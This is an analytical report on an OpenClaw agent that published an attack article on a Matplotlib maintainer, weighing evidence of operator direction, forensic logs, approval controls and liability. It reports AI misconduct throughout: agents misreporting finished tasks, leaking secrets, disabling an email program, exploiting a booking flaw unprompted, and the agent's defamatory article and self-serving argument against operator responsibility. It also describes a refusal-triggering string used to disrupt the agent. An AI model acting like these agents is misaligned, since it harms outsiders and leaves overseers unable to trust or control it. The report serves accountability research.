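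The paper describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information, damaged their own systems and used up computing resources in loops. Some accepted a false identity or passed unsafe habits to other agents. One agent, trying to keep a secret, disabled its entire email program because it had no tool for deleting a message. It did not properly check that the information was gone.

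In the last of the eleven cases, agents shared libelous claims among themselves. This case is the closest to the Matplotlib incident. It also happened on isolated virtual machines, but these did not restrict what an agent could say about someone, since the agents needed email and Discord for their ordinary work. Because the participants were deliberately provoking failures and the libel spread among agents, the case is better evidence that agents will pass on damaging claims than that one would start a public attack unprompted.

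In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. This is a problem for any operator who supervises an agent by reading its reports, as MJ Rathbun's did. A daily review would be more reliable if it also covered the account's GitHub activity, which the operator can check without relying on the agent's reports.

The paper also covers five unsuccessful attempts. The agents refused to help fake emails, did not tamper with data they could have changed directly, and rejected an attempt at manipulation. In one case, agents warned each other about a suspicious request. The study was exploratory, with six agents and cases the researchers selected, so it does not measure how often agents fail. It does show that such agent failures can happen in a realistic setup.

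The researchers were surprised by how seldom their agents acted on their own. The agents hardly ever used heartbeats or cron jobs to plan work for themselves, and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently. This was partly because faulty timers often kept scheduled tasks from running. But even after the researchers updated the software on 10 February, they did not see agents plan their own work without explicit instructions.

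MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have given such instructions. If the study's agents are typical, much of MJ Rathbun's independence came from those instructions rather than from OpenClaw's defaults. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows which models MJ Rathbun used, and its scheduled tasks may have worked better than those of the study's agents.

In the study, the researchers place their agents at L2 on a scale of autonomy that runs from L0 to L5. Agents at this level can complete parts of a task alone but do not reliably recognize when they should hand over to a person. Holding every public action for approval is therefore safer than telling the model to ask "when in doubt".

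### Unattended work as the purpose

An obvious objection to these controls is that people install OpenClaw to get work done without their involvement. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to act proactively. In Fortune (2026), the researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer says the fundamental tension in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous. He argues that OpenClaw's developers can fix individual flaws but cannot easily remove the risk of an agent acting on its own, since this autonomy is what attracts users.

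OpenClaw makes the same appeal in its announcement of version 2.0. In one example, a user's brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find the answer and send it to the brother, and "The Claw just does it". If the user had to approve each search of the mailbox, it would be faster for them to look for the receipt themselves.

This argument is strong against requiring approval for every command, but much weaker against requiring it for publishing. In the iPad example, the user has asked for a particular message to a particular person, but according to the operator, nobody had asked for an article about Shambaugh. MJ Rathbun could have worked unattended for nearly all of its 59 hours and still waited for a person's approval before posting a blog entry.

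Holding publications for approval would not prevent every harm to outsiders. TechSpot (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and, unprompted, used it to jump the queue. It published nothing, and the man wanted the booking, so an approval request would have helped only if it had shown how the agent planned to get the place.

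### OpenClaw 2.0

By May 2026, OpenClaw had removed the most misleading part of its defaults. According to its *Exec tool* documentation, a command explicitly sent to the sandbox now failed if sandboxing was off, instead of running on the computer without approval. But the default for commands sent directly to the computer had become more permissive. In February, OpenClaw asked the user about programs that were not on the list, whereas by May its documented default was "YOLO mode", which runs commands without asking.

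OpenClaw 2.0, also numbered 2026.8.1, came out on 30 August 2026 and made larger changes. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) describes approvals tied to an exact command, session and person. If someone changes a script after the user approves it, OpenClaw checks again before running it. Users can answer approval requests from a phone, and stopping a run cancels its open requests.

A user can give a recurring job standing approval, for example by allowing an hourly check once instead of every hour. The user can see how often the job has used the approval and can withdraw it, in which case the next run needs new approval. Each session can have its own level of access, from read-only to full. Scheduled work keeps the restrictions of the session that created it, so an agent that sets its own reminders, as MJ Rathbun did, can't gain wider permissions by scheduling a task for later.

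These safeguards are mostly optional. According to the release notes, "Direct execution remains the default", and existing sessions without an access level keep their earlier permissions. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend*, a settings page from October, still lists the sandbox as off by default, although administrators can now require it for particular groups of users. The new store for passwords and keys can keep them out of the text given to the model, but does not encrypt them on disk. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) notes that OpenClaw still leaves more of the security configuration to its users than services that run agents on a company's own computers do.

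An operator who set up MJ Rathbun today with the default settings would therefore still not be asked to approve an article before the agent published it. The stricter settings would give the operator more control than in February, because a reusable approval can now apply to exact arguments instead of a whole program. The operator could allow `git commit` and still require approval for `git push`. But a reusable approval for `git push` in the blog's folder would probably cover every later article, since the command stays the same when the text changes. To check the articles, the operator would have to read the files before each push and approve each push separately.

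## Evidence on whether the agent acted alone

After the operator came forward, Shambaugh reviewed the evidence on whether a person was behind the article about him. In The Shamblog, he describes three possible explanations and gives his odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone | 75% | It wrote and published the article without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it |
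| The operator directed it | 20% | The operator told the agent to write the article, or saw it happening and approved |
| A human posed as an agent | 5% | A person wrote the article, or had a chatbot write it in an ordinary chat |

These odds are a personal judgment, not a calculation, and most of the uncertainty is about the operator's role. Proof that software wrote the article, rather than a human posing as an agent, would raise the chance that the agent acted alone only from 75% to 79%, because the operator could still have told the agent to write it.

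The distinction between an agent acting alone and a directed one is not clear. If the operator answered the agent about Shambaugh's closing comment with the usual "you respond, dont ask me", the operator had prompted a response but had neither ordered nor seen an attack. This seems to fit Shambaugh's definitions of an agent acting alone, which allow for minimal operator involvement.

Shambaugh's later list also counts an operator who made the soul document combative under the 75% for the agent "acting alone". In an earlier post on The Shamblog, before the operator released the document, he had grouped an order in it to retaliate with direct prompting by a human. An agent "acting alone" in the later sense may still have been following a person's instructions on how to behave in a dispute.

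### The activity data

In the same earlier post, Shambaugh asked for statistics on when the account was active. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to compile them. Shambaugh used that method to collect a more complete record of the account's GitHub activity and published it for download.

According to The Shamblog, the account worked at regular intervals throughout the 59-hour block, which also includes the pull request and the apology. The article appeared eight hours into the block, and the agent linked to it at 05:23 UTC on Wednesday, so the block probably ran from about 21:20 UTC on Tuesday to about 08:20 UTC on Friday. Shambaugh's "Tuesday evening" and "Friday morning" therefore seem to be in UTC.

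Shambaugh considers the 59-hour block of activity good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is certainly good evidence of automation, because a person posing as an agent could hardly have worked at regular intervals for that long without a script or several helpers.

The block is much weaker evidence on whether the agent acted alone or received an order. A commenter on Hacker News asked how activity before and after the article could show that no human was behind it. The objection is sound, because an operator could have typed one instruction in under a minute, and the agent's activity before and after would have looked the same. Shambaugh himself wrote, in the post with the data, that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the article, and that someone might have started the session with instructions to hit back at anyone who got in the way.

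He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have shown when a person was awake, but set the result aside. The agent was often responding to other people, so he thought the plot reflected the habits of GitHub users in the United States more than the agent's own. The time of the article is also inconclusive, because it was late evening on the American west coast and early morning in central Europe, and an operator in either place could have been at a computer.

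A more direct test would be to look for a break in the pattern shortly before the article. If the account otherwise acted on a timer, an extra run then might mean that someone had sent it a message, but one of the agent's own reminders could also have started the run.

### Speed, style and apostrophes

Shambaugh argues that the agent researched him and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words each too quickly for a person to have done it by hand. The first post alone doesn't show this, because about five hours passed between the closure and the comment linking to the post, enough time for a person to look up a maintainer and write 1,100 words. The argument is stronger for the posts taken together, because the account published a second long post the same day and kept working on other projects.

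Even so, the speed is evidence only against a person having written the article without help. Someone who asked an agent or a chatbot for it would have had it within minutes. The invented details in the article are typical of a language model, but a model can invent details whether or not a person asked for the text.

The style of the agent's posts also suggests that a model wrote them. Shambaugh cites their dashes, bold type, headings, lists and short leading questions, and a tone that is equally solemn about everything. The operator's statement wanders and has many spelling mistakes, so Shambaugh thinks a different author wrote it. But one Hacker News commenter was almost certain that the operator had used AI to write the statement, and another pointed out that an agent could just as easily claim to be a human typing.

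The apostrophes are a less subjective clue. The agent's posts have straight apostrophes (U+0027 in Unicode), which most keyboards produce. The operator's statement has curly ones (U+2019), which word processors usually substitute automatically. Shambaugh infers that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it into the blog. This supports the idea that there was a real agent and a separate person. It does not show whether that person had asked for the article, because the agent's text would have had straight apostrophes either way.

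The same test gives a result for the soul document that Shambaugh doesn't mention. In the copy on The Shamblog, all four apostrophes in the item "Don't stand down" are curly, while every other apostrophe in the file is straight. The item therefore probably entered the file separately from the text around it. Someone may have pasted it from a word processor or sent it from a phone, since both often turn straight apostrophes into curly ones.

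The operator is the most likely source, given the curly apostrophes in the statement. But some language models also produce them, and the operator switched between models. The agent could also have copied the line from a web page. If the operator wrote it, a person gave the agent the instruction that best fits the attack. That still would not show when the line was added to the file or that anyone ordered the article. "Champion Free Speech", the other item of unknown origin, contains no apostrophes, so this test can't be applied to it.

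### The account's behavior

The best evidence against a human posing as an agent is the account's activity before the dispute. It already had a website, a series of posts and the copies of other projects listed on Rathbun's profile page. An impostor would have had to prepare all this for a dispute that nobody could foresee.

To support the possibility that a person was posing as the agent, Shambaugh mentions that no such attack had happened before and cites Li's study of Moltbook. The study adds little here because it measured only how regularly accounts posted.

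It is harder to dismiss a mixed case, in which the agent was real but a person stepped in for one article. One Hacker News commenter suggested that the operator saw the rejection, wrote a nasty post and published it under the agent's name. This does not fit neatly into any of Shambaugh's explanations, and the earlier activity is not evidence against it. The later statement proved that the operator could publish on the blog. The article's style suggests that such a person would have used a language model to write it, which would be much like ordering the agent to write it.

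Shambaugh also argues that there was little reason to expect the article to go viral. This is evidence against an operator having ordered it for publicity, since a small change to a charting library is unlikely to attract much attention. An operator could still have ordered it out of annoyance.

The apology has a similar weakness as evidence. The agent apologized within the same 59 hours and attacked nobody else, which Shambaugh considers inconsistent with trolling. An operator who wanted to prolong the quarrel would hardly have allowed an apology, but one who had ordered the article in anger might have backed down when other programmers objected.

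If the operator's message about acting more professionally came before the apology, a human probably prompted the apology, at least in part. The published extracts don't show when the operator sent the message.

The attack article stayed online after the apology, which Shambaugh sees as a sign that no operator was present. That inference is hard to reconcile with the operator's statement. An operator who had heard about the reaction could have checked the blog and taken the article down, but could also have left it up out of indifference or approval.

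Before the operator came forward, the agent wrote in a comment quoted by The Shamblog that it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing" only after the Matplotlib incident. This agrees with the order of events in the operator's later statement, which the agent could not have copied because its comment came first.

However, the wording does not match. The operator claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" in response to the criticism. The agent may have embellished that message, or the operator may have given more guidance over the following days than they reported. Shambaugh advises against relying much on the agent's comment, because the agent also named itself there as the source of the guidance.

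### The confession and the cryptocurrency

Shambaugh treats the operator's decision to come forward as evidence that the agent acted alone, because the operator could have tried to stay hidden. He treats the six-day delay, the anonymity and the half-hearted apology as evidence that the operator directed the agent. None of this distinguishes well between the two explanations. An operator who had only been careless also had reasons to delay and stay anonymous, including the death threats that one Hacker News commenter expected, and one who had ordered the attack could have come forward to deny it. The matching copies of the soul document don't help much either, since the operator could write to the blog where both appeared.

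The cryptocurrency called RATHBUN suggests a financial motive. In a pump-and-dump scheme, the creators of a token attract buyers to raise its price and then sell their own holdings. Shambaugh lists the token as evidence that the operator may have staged the affair, but thinks opportunistic strangers are more likely to have created it. The token appeared only after the story had started to spread on Hacker News, which supports his view, because someone who had planned the attack for money could have had it ready beforehand. Without evidence of who created or sold it, the token is only weak evidence that the operator staged the affair.

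### "I did tell it what to say"

The operator's sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" is probably missing a "not". It sits between two denials with no punctuation before or after it, and the three clauses look like a list of denials that lost its line breaks. Just before them, the operator claims not to know why the agent wrote the article. The operator's typical message to the agent, "respond how you want", is also the opposite of dictating a reply.

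The AI Incident Database has the same wording, but the passage probably came from Shambaugh's post, so it doesn't independently confirm that he copied the sentence correctly. The Decoder reports the statement as a claim that the operator did not initiate the article or read it before publication.

Read literally, the sentence may also mean that the operator gave the agent general directions on how to answer people but did not order this attack. That would still be more involvement than the operator admits in the rest of the statement. The sentence is too badly written to be evidence that the operator directed the agent.

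### Sceptics and the press

Schneier (2026) reposted Shambaugh's summary of the case on his security blog, under the title *Malicious AI*. In the first comment, Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. The operator's statement only partly answers this objection, because it includes the standing description of the agent's character but not the message, reminder or timer that started the run in which the agent wrote the article.

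Some sceptics argue from precedent. A Hacker News commenter thought it far more likely that a person had got angry and written a mean post than that a new kind of machine behavior had appeared exactly once. People do often write angry posts, but OpenClaw agents with their own GitHub accounts had existed for only a few weeks, so the lack of earlier cases is weak evidence against the agent having acted alone.

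In a separate Hacker News discussion, another programmer described running Claude Code in a loop with simple instructions. When asked to write software libraries, it also tried to publish them, and when asked to write a book, it moved on to marketing copy and emails to editors. This is an anecdote, and nobody was attacked in it, but it suggests that an agent left to itself may extend an assignment to include publishing.

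Shambaugh argued on The Shamblog that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such an article if someone asked on their websites. A reader replied that asking for an emotional response to discrimination would be enough, without requesting a "hit piece". If so, a brief and fairly innocent instruction could have produced the article, and its harshness doesn't show how much a human contributed.

Press accounts varied in how much autonomy they assumed. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* stated that there was "no way of knowing" from the available information whether the agent had acted autonomously or a human was pretending to be an AI. This was reasonable before the operator came forward. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* described the agent as "likely prompted by its operator" but gave no evidence.

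The retracted Ars Technica story shows the risk of relying on press coverage of the case. The reporter, Benj Edwards, was ill and tried to use Claude to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog, which blocks AI programs. He then turned to ChatGPT, and the story presented its paraphrases as Shambaugh's own words. The retraction concerned these quotations, not the account of what the agent did. Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to make this clear because some readers already doubted the events themselves. Much of the other coverage also draws on his blog, so several articles calling the agent autonomous do not amount to several independent confirmations.

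### A research classification

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) treats the case as an agent acting against its operator's intentions. The researchers, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 that included screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. A language model scored the posts from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, which the study defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The researchers found 698 separate incidents with scores of at least 5. The Matplotlib case was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9.

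Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the score by judging how serious and credible an incident looked from the post and its images. The score is not a probability that the agent acted alone. In a test on 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that it applied the scoring rules much as a person would, but neither the model nor the reviewers had access to the agents' logs.

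Shaffer Shane and colleagues judge the operator's intentions from the prompt that the operator released, which they describe as not explicitly designed to trigger such behavior. That is a fair description of the soul document. But the operator released it several days after the article, and it would not contain an order sent in a chat message. Their classification is therefore based on the operator's material and is not additional evidence that the operator's story is true.

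The word "scheming" also fits the case poorly, because the agent attacked Shambaugh in public and published a log of how it did so. The study's broader label, "scheming-related", fits better because it includes misaligned behavior without secrecy.

### Records that could settle the question

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines which traces OpenClaw leaves on a computer. Gruber and Hilgert installed version 2026.2.2-3, from early February, on a virtual machine. After each action, they saved an image of the disk and compared it with the previous one to see which files had changed. The table applies their findings to the Matplotlib case.

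| Record | What it contains | What it could show about the article |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, model output, tool calls and their results | Whether a human message led to it |
| Scheduled jobs | The timing and text of each reminder | Whether a reminder called for it |
| Job histories | When each job ran and how it ended | Whether a timer started the run |
| Settings and their backups | Models, channels and permissions, with dates | What the agent was allowed to do |
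| Workspace files | The soul document and notes | The agent's standing instructions, if copied at the time |
| Runtime logs | Events during each run | Whether someone had removed tool calls from a transcript |

The transcripts would be the most useful evidence. An investigator could find the command that published the article and trace the run back to what started it. A message from the operator asking for a post about Shambaugh would prove that the operator directed the agent to write it. A scheduled check followed by the agent's own research would support the operator's denial, as long as no relevant instruction appeared earlier in the conversation or in the agent's files.

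Even a transcript could be misread, because OpenClaw can label a message as coming from the user when the agent sent it to a subagent, a temporary helper that works on part of a task. Messages sent through Telegram are easier to attribute because the transcript includes the sender's name, account number and the time. The transcript also records changes of model during a session, so it could show which model wrote the article.

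Transcripts could also help establish the history of the soul document. They record the text of changes the agent makes with its own tools, but not edits a person makes directly. If a transcript showed the agent reading "Don't stand down" in the file, with no earlier edit in which the agent added it, someone else probably had.

Some of the evidence may not have lasted until the operator came forward. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, but only when the logging system starts or its settings change, so logs from 11 February could have disappeared within days. Transcripts last longer, and when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript instead of erasing it.

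The files would not fully show why the model wrote what it did. Some transcripts include the model's reasoning, but many companies supply only a summary, which may leave out what influenced the answer. Running the agent again would not settle the question either. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed HEARTBEAT.md, depending on what else was in the prompt.

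They suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate. If the operator's account is true, the article best fits the second category, because the agent had instructions to blog about its engagement on GitHub. Shambaugh's list has no separate category for ambiguous instructions. An investigator with only the public evidence would have to classify the article as indeterminate.

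The operator may have destroyed the files that could change this. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reported on 21 February that the operator was deleting the agent's machine, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". According to the notice on the agent's GitHub profile, all activity would end on 17 February.

Shambaugh had asked the operator to stop the agent, but his published requests do not include deleting the machine. He had also asked to see the history of the soul document, which was probably stored on that machine. If the operator's denial was true, they had a good reason to keep the transcripts, so the announced deletion counts slightly against the denial. It is far from proof, since someone embarrassed by a failed experiment might also want to delete the machine.

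If the operator kept a copy, it might not be genuine, because the transcripts are text files that their owner can edit. Records held by the model companies would be harder to falsify. The company whose model wrote the article would have received any order given in that session, but it may not have kept the request. An order given in another session might have gone to a competitor.

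## Who could identify, stop or answer for the agent

Someone harmed by an AI agent may want to find out who runs it, have it switched off, and hold a person responsible, and different parties can help with each. GitHub could have suspended MJ Rathbun's account without knowing who the operator was. A model company might have been able to find the operator's customer account without being to blame for the article. Only the operator could have come forward, stopped the agent and answered for it.

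### The operator and OpenClaw's developers

The operator controlled the machine and could have switched the agent off at any time. Revoking the agent's GitHub token would have stopped it from posting there but left it running. The operator learned from the agent's messages about the hostile reaction but let the agent continue for six more days.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but it is unclear whether he did so before the shutdown notice appeared on the agent's GitHub profile. Slashdot reports that the operator deleted a virtual private server along with the virtual machine. Customers usually rent such servers, so a hosting company may also have had the operator's payment details. Nobody has publicly named that company.

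Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that he had found clues to the anonymous operator's location and demographic, but he kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt.

OpenClaw's developers had much less control. In his first post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh pointed out that the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and that no central actor could shut such agents down. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenClaw's MIT license, a standard license for free software, gives users rights that the developers cannot withdraw. The developers could make later versions safer, but they apparently had no way to find or stop this agent. Nothing suggests they knew about the agent before the article appeared.

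### The model companies

The companies that supplied the models were better placed to find the operator. Every request to a hosted model comes from a customer account, and the company can warn the customer, slow the account down or close it. Because the operator switched between companies, each saw only part of the work, but any of them could have blocked the agent's access to the models it supplied.

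The account behind an agent is hard to identify. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the person harmed sees what the agent does but not the account behind it, while the model company sees the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. Even large companies have this problem. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack traffic to OpenAI. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met.

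Chocron and colleagues propose using a canary, a distinctive piece of text that an authorized investigator places where the agent will read it. For example, when the agent reads a support message containing the code RMA-7T4Q19, it sends the code to the model. The investigator then asks the model company to search its logs for the code within a narrow period. An operator may try to avoid detection by having software rewrite incoming text before it reaches the model, so the researchers also developed canaries from features the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call.

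In tests, exact strings worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide. The method requires the model company's cooperation and does not cover models that run on the operator's own hardware.

In the Matplotlib case, an investigator might have been able to use the article about Shambaugh, which was distinctive, without planting anything. If a hosted model wrote the article, the model company had the text before GitHub did. Searching the model's output from the hours before publication could have identified the operator's account, if the company had kept the record. The investigator would have had to ask several companies, because nobody outside knew which model the agent was using. No company is known to have run such a search or acted against the account.

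Strangers apparently tried to disrupt the agent with a string of text that makes Claude refuse to answer. Readers commenting on The Shamblog reported that people had posted it all over the agent's repositories and comments, and gave this as the reason Claude would not discuss the case with Shambaugh. The string could also have interrupted the agent while it was running on Claude, but probably not while it was running on another company's model.

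### GitHub, Moltbook and Matplotlib

GitHub hosted the account and the blog, so it could have taken both offline. Its rules required an email address for the account. Suspending the account would have stopped the agent's work on GitHub but not the agent itself, which had tried to register with GitLab on the day of the attack.

Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record. But that record includes the attack on him, which was still online when Nguyen and colleagues consulted it on 9 March. Published reports on the case do not mention GitHub taking any action against the account.

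Moltbook could have blocked the agent only on its own site. It might have been able to help identify the operator, since joining required the owner to confirm the registration from an X account, but nobody has reported asking Moltbook to do so.

Matplotlib's maintainers knew from the agent's website that it ran on OpenClaw, but they didn't know who operated it. They could reject its contributions, block it from the project's pages and report it to GitHub. They closed the pull request and later restricted the discussion thread, but they had no control over the agent's blog.

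### Rules at Matplotlib and other projects

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the AI policies of six open-source projects and foundations, using public records up to 7 May 2026. It scores each policy from 0 to 5 on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and maintainer workload. The table shows the scores for responsibility and enforcement, and the total for all six criteria.

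| Project or foundation | Autonomous agents | Responsibility | Enforcement | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Prohibited | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Matplotlib | Prohibited | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| OpenInfra | Not addressed | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| SymPy | Not addressed | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Apache Software Foundation | Not addressed | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | Not addressed | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Only Matplotlib and LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, had rules for autonomous agents. LLVM also bars the use of AI on "good first issue" tasks, the kind Matplotlib had reserved for beginners. Matplotlib's guide forbids bots and agents from commenting or opening issues or pull requests, and the project may ban offenders or report them to GitHub. The other four policies make the contributor responsible but do not cover contributions that no person approved.

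The explicit wording about autonomous agents in Matplotlib's guide may be newer than the incident. Manita and Amari write that Matplotlib closed the pull request under a standing ban on such agents, but they quote a 2026 version of the guide, and Shambaugh's first post describes only a requirement for a human who could show they understood the code.

The scores also need some caution. The paper gives OpenInfra, Apache and the Linux Foundation each a 4 for licensing, which on its scale means that a mandatory rule explicitly covers autonomous agents, but none of them addresses such agents.

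SymPy's developers had been discussing a rise in poor AI-generated contributions since October 2025, and in January Jason Moore drafted a policy for people who use AI tools. The agent submitted a pull request weeks later, on 11 or 12 February (the paper gives both dates). SymPy contributors flagged and rejected the pull request, but found that their policy assumed a human contributor.

On 13 February, Manita, the paper's first author, proposed a restriction on autonomous agents and a checkbox to confirm human verification. SymPy closed the proposal on 9 March without adopting it, and the related issue was still open on 7 May.

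Such rules let a project refuse an agent's work, but they do not cover what the agent publishes on a blog hosted elsewhere. Matplotlib has the highest enforcement score in the sample, yet the agent attacked one of its maintainers. None of the six policies limits how many contributions an account can submit. Such a limit would slow agents down without requiring anyone to identify them.

### Responsible in theory, untraceable in practice

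Shambaugh's argument for new rules runs through his posts on The Shamblog and has five steps:

1. People stay honest in public partly because others can identify them and hold their conduct against them.
2. This does not work on an agent, because someone can edit, copy or delete it, and blaming it corrects nothing.
3. No company controls all these agents, so no company can shut them down.
4. In theory, whoever deployed an agent is responsible for it, but in practice nobody can trace the agent to that person.
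5. Governments therefore need policies on AI identification, operator liability and traceable ownership, and platforms should have to enforce them.

Shambaugh illustrates the first step with the quotations that Ars Technica fabricated. Readers knew which publication and reporter to blame, and both apologized.

The fourth step is the weakest. Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable" in February, but on 9 March he described a way to trace it in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview with Weiss for a magazine for actuaries. He said someone could subpoena GitHub for the account's email address, then subpoena the email provider, and perhaps reach a person.

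Chocron and colleagues also consider existing methods sufficient for investigating a single incident, but difficult to repeat for large numbers of agents. An agent like MJ Rathbun can therefore be traced, but doing so is slow and expensive. This still supports much of Shambaugh's argument, since few people would go to court over a blog post.

The third step is true of OpenClaw agents as a group. But GitHub could have cut off this agent's account and blog, and a model company could have closed the account the agent was using.

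Before the operator came forward, the agent argued in a comment on its website's GitHub page that operators should not be held responsible. It wrote that an employer can correct, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its system prompt. This is wrong, because an operator can also change the model, remove tools, revoke access or switch the agent off, which is more control than any employer has over an employee.

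The agent also wrote that a boss who objects only afterward is less responsible than one who urges restraint beforehand. Normally the reverse is true, because an advance warning counts in the boss's favor.

### What existing law covers

Some legal scholars doubt that AI agents need a new body of law. Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, defends, with some qualifications, negligence (the failure to take reasonable care) as the main basis for AI liability. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* includes a similar argument from Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven that AI agents do not require a fundamental change in the law.

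The agent cannot be a defendant, because an AI system has no legal personhood and therefore no duties, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains. Accountability generally falls on the people and organizations behind an agent, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026).

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy alone as a defense. If California law applied, the operator could not escape liability just by showing that the agent had acted on its own, but Shambaugh would still have to prove his claim.

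In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the court rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's business. The comparison with MJ Rathbun is loose, since Google is a company that ran both the AI and the page, but the ruling suggests that a court may treat AI text as the words of whoever publishes it.

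In *Acting with AI*, a Stanford University paper, Yao (2026) divides the Matplotlib incident, one of four cases discussed, into stages. When the operator told the agent to fix bugs and blog about the work, the operator chose the goal and the agent chose the means. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client is generally not liable for methods the client did not control.

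The agent may have left its task altogether when it began attacking Shambaugh. Yao compares that to a "frolic", in which an employee departs from their work for personal purposes and the employer is not automatically liable. Under either comparison, much of the liability moves from the operator to a developer or deployer whose system could publish harmful claims without review. The operator may still be liable for their own carelessness, depending on how much autonomy they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

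Yao accepts that a user who knowingly gives up review may bear more of the fault, so the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" would count against the operator. But Yao does not think permission to send replies covers inventing damaging claims about someone.

Shifting liability to a developer is harder here than Yao's general scheme suggests. OpenClaw is free software with hundreds of contributors, but US product liability mainly concerns businesses that sell or distribute products. The operator installed it, chose the models and left the agent free to publish, so the operator was arguably the deployer too. The license's disclaimer of liability probably would not decide a claim by Shambaugh, who never agreed to the license as a user of the agent.

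Yao also proposes that if logs are missing, courts draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled them. For MJ Rathbun, that would be the operator, who announced the deletion of the machine.

The article's content may be the bigger obstacle to a lawsuit. Defamation generally requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and much of the article was speculation about Shambaugh's feelings. He called it defamatory on his blog, but told Weiss he did not think it was libelous because the untrue parts were not seriously damaging. A false accusation of a crime would have made a much stronger case. A negligence claim would also be difficult, since negligence rarely covers harm to reputation alone.

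The law can therefore reach an operator in principle, while Shambaugh may have had no good claim over this particular article.

### The cost of identifying everyone

The weakness of the defamation claim also makes it harder to trace the operator through the courts, because US courts often require evidence of a valid claim before they order a company to unmask an anonymous speaker. This requirement protects people who criticize an employer or fear harassment, and it would have protected MJ Rathbun's operator if the article was unkind but lawful.

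Many open-source contributors use pseudonyms, and a platform cannot reliably tell from their code whether they are people or agents. A rule that every agent must have a named owner could therefore lead platforms to check the identity of human contributors too. Those with the most to lose from exposure might stop contributing, and a determined operator could still use someone else's identity.

Manita and Amari suggest that platforms flag bot accounts, verify agents' identities and let users report autonomous agents as a separate category. Labeling bot accounts would burden contributors less than requiring public names, but a label would have added little here because the agent's website already identified it as an OpenClaw agent. Confidential contact details would have been more useful if someone had checked them.

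Srinivasan (2026) argues that even a complete log of an agent's actions would not show who must answer for them unless identity standards tied agents to their developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports a similar concern among workshop participants, who feared a "traceability crisis" because current logging assumes an identifiable human behind each action.

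The canary method doesn't require everyone to register in advance, because an investigator looks for an account only after an incident. But it can still intrude on privacy, because a model company may have to search the conversations of many customers to find one. Chocron and colleagues would limit these searches by requiring authorized requests, narrow time windows and a record of every search. These limits would matter most if a government wanted to unmask a critic who used an agent.

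### Whether accountability was possible

Nguyen and colleagues go further than Shambaugh and argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". They developed 20 conditions from 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then looked for them in OpenClaw's documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's account. They found 17, including a supply chain in which no one accepts liability and an agent that was the only visible actor.

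Some of these findings are too strong for the Matplotlib case. The paper says the agent went from pull request to article too fast for any human oversight, but several hours passed between the two, and the operator could have required approval for blog posts. It calls the chain of causes impossible to reconstruct, although the agent's transcripts might have shown it if the operator had kept them. It also says nobody considered a legal remedy, but Shambaugh discussed a slander claim and subpoenas with Weiss.

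The paper concedes that changes to rules, liability or incentives could resolve most of the conditions. The permanent condition is that an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse, but the law can deal with this by making a human liable. The count of 17 is therefore better evidence for the reforms Shambaugh wants than for the view that nobody could have answered for the agent.

*The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) raises the harder case of agents with no owner. MJ Rathbun had an owner, who could be liable once identified.

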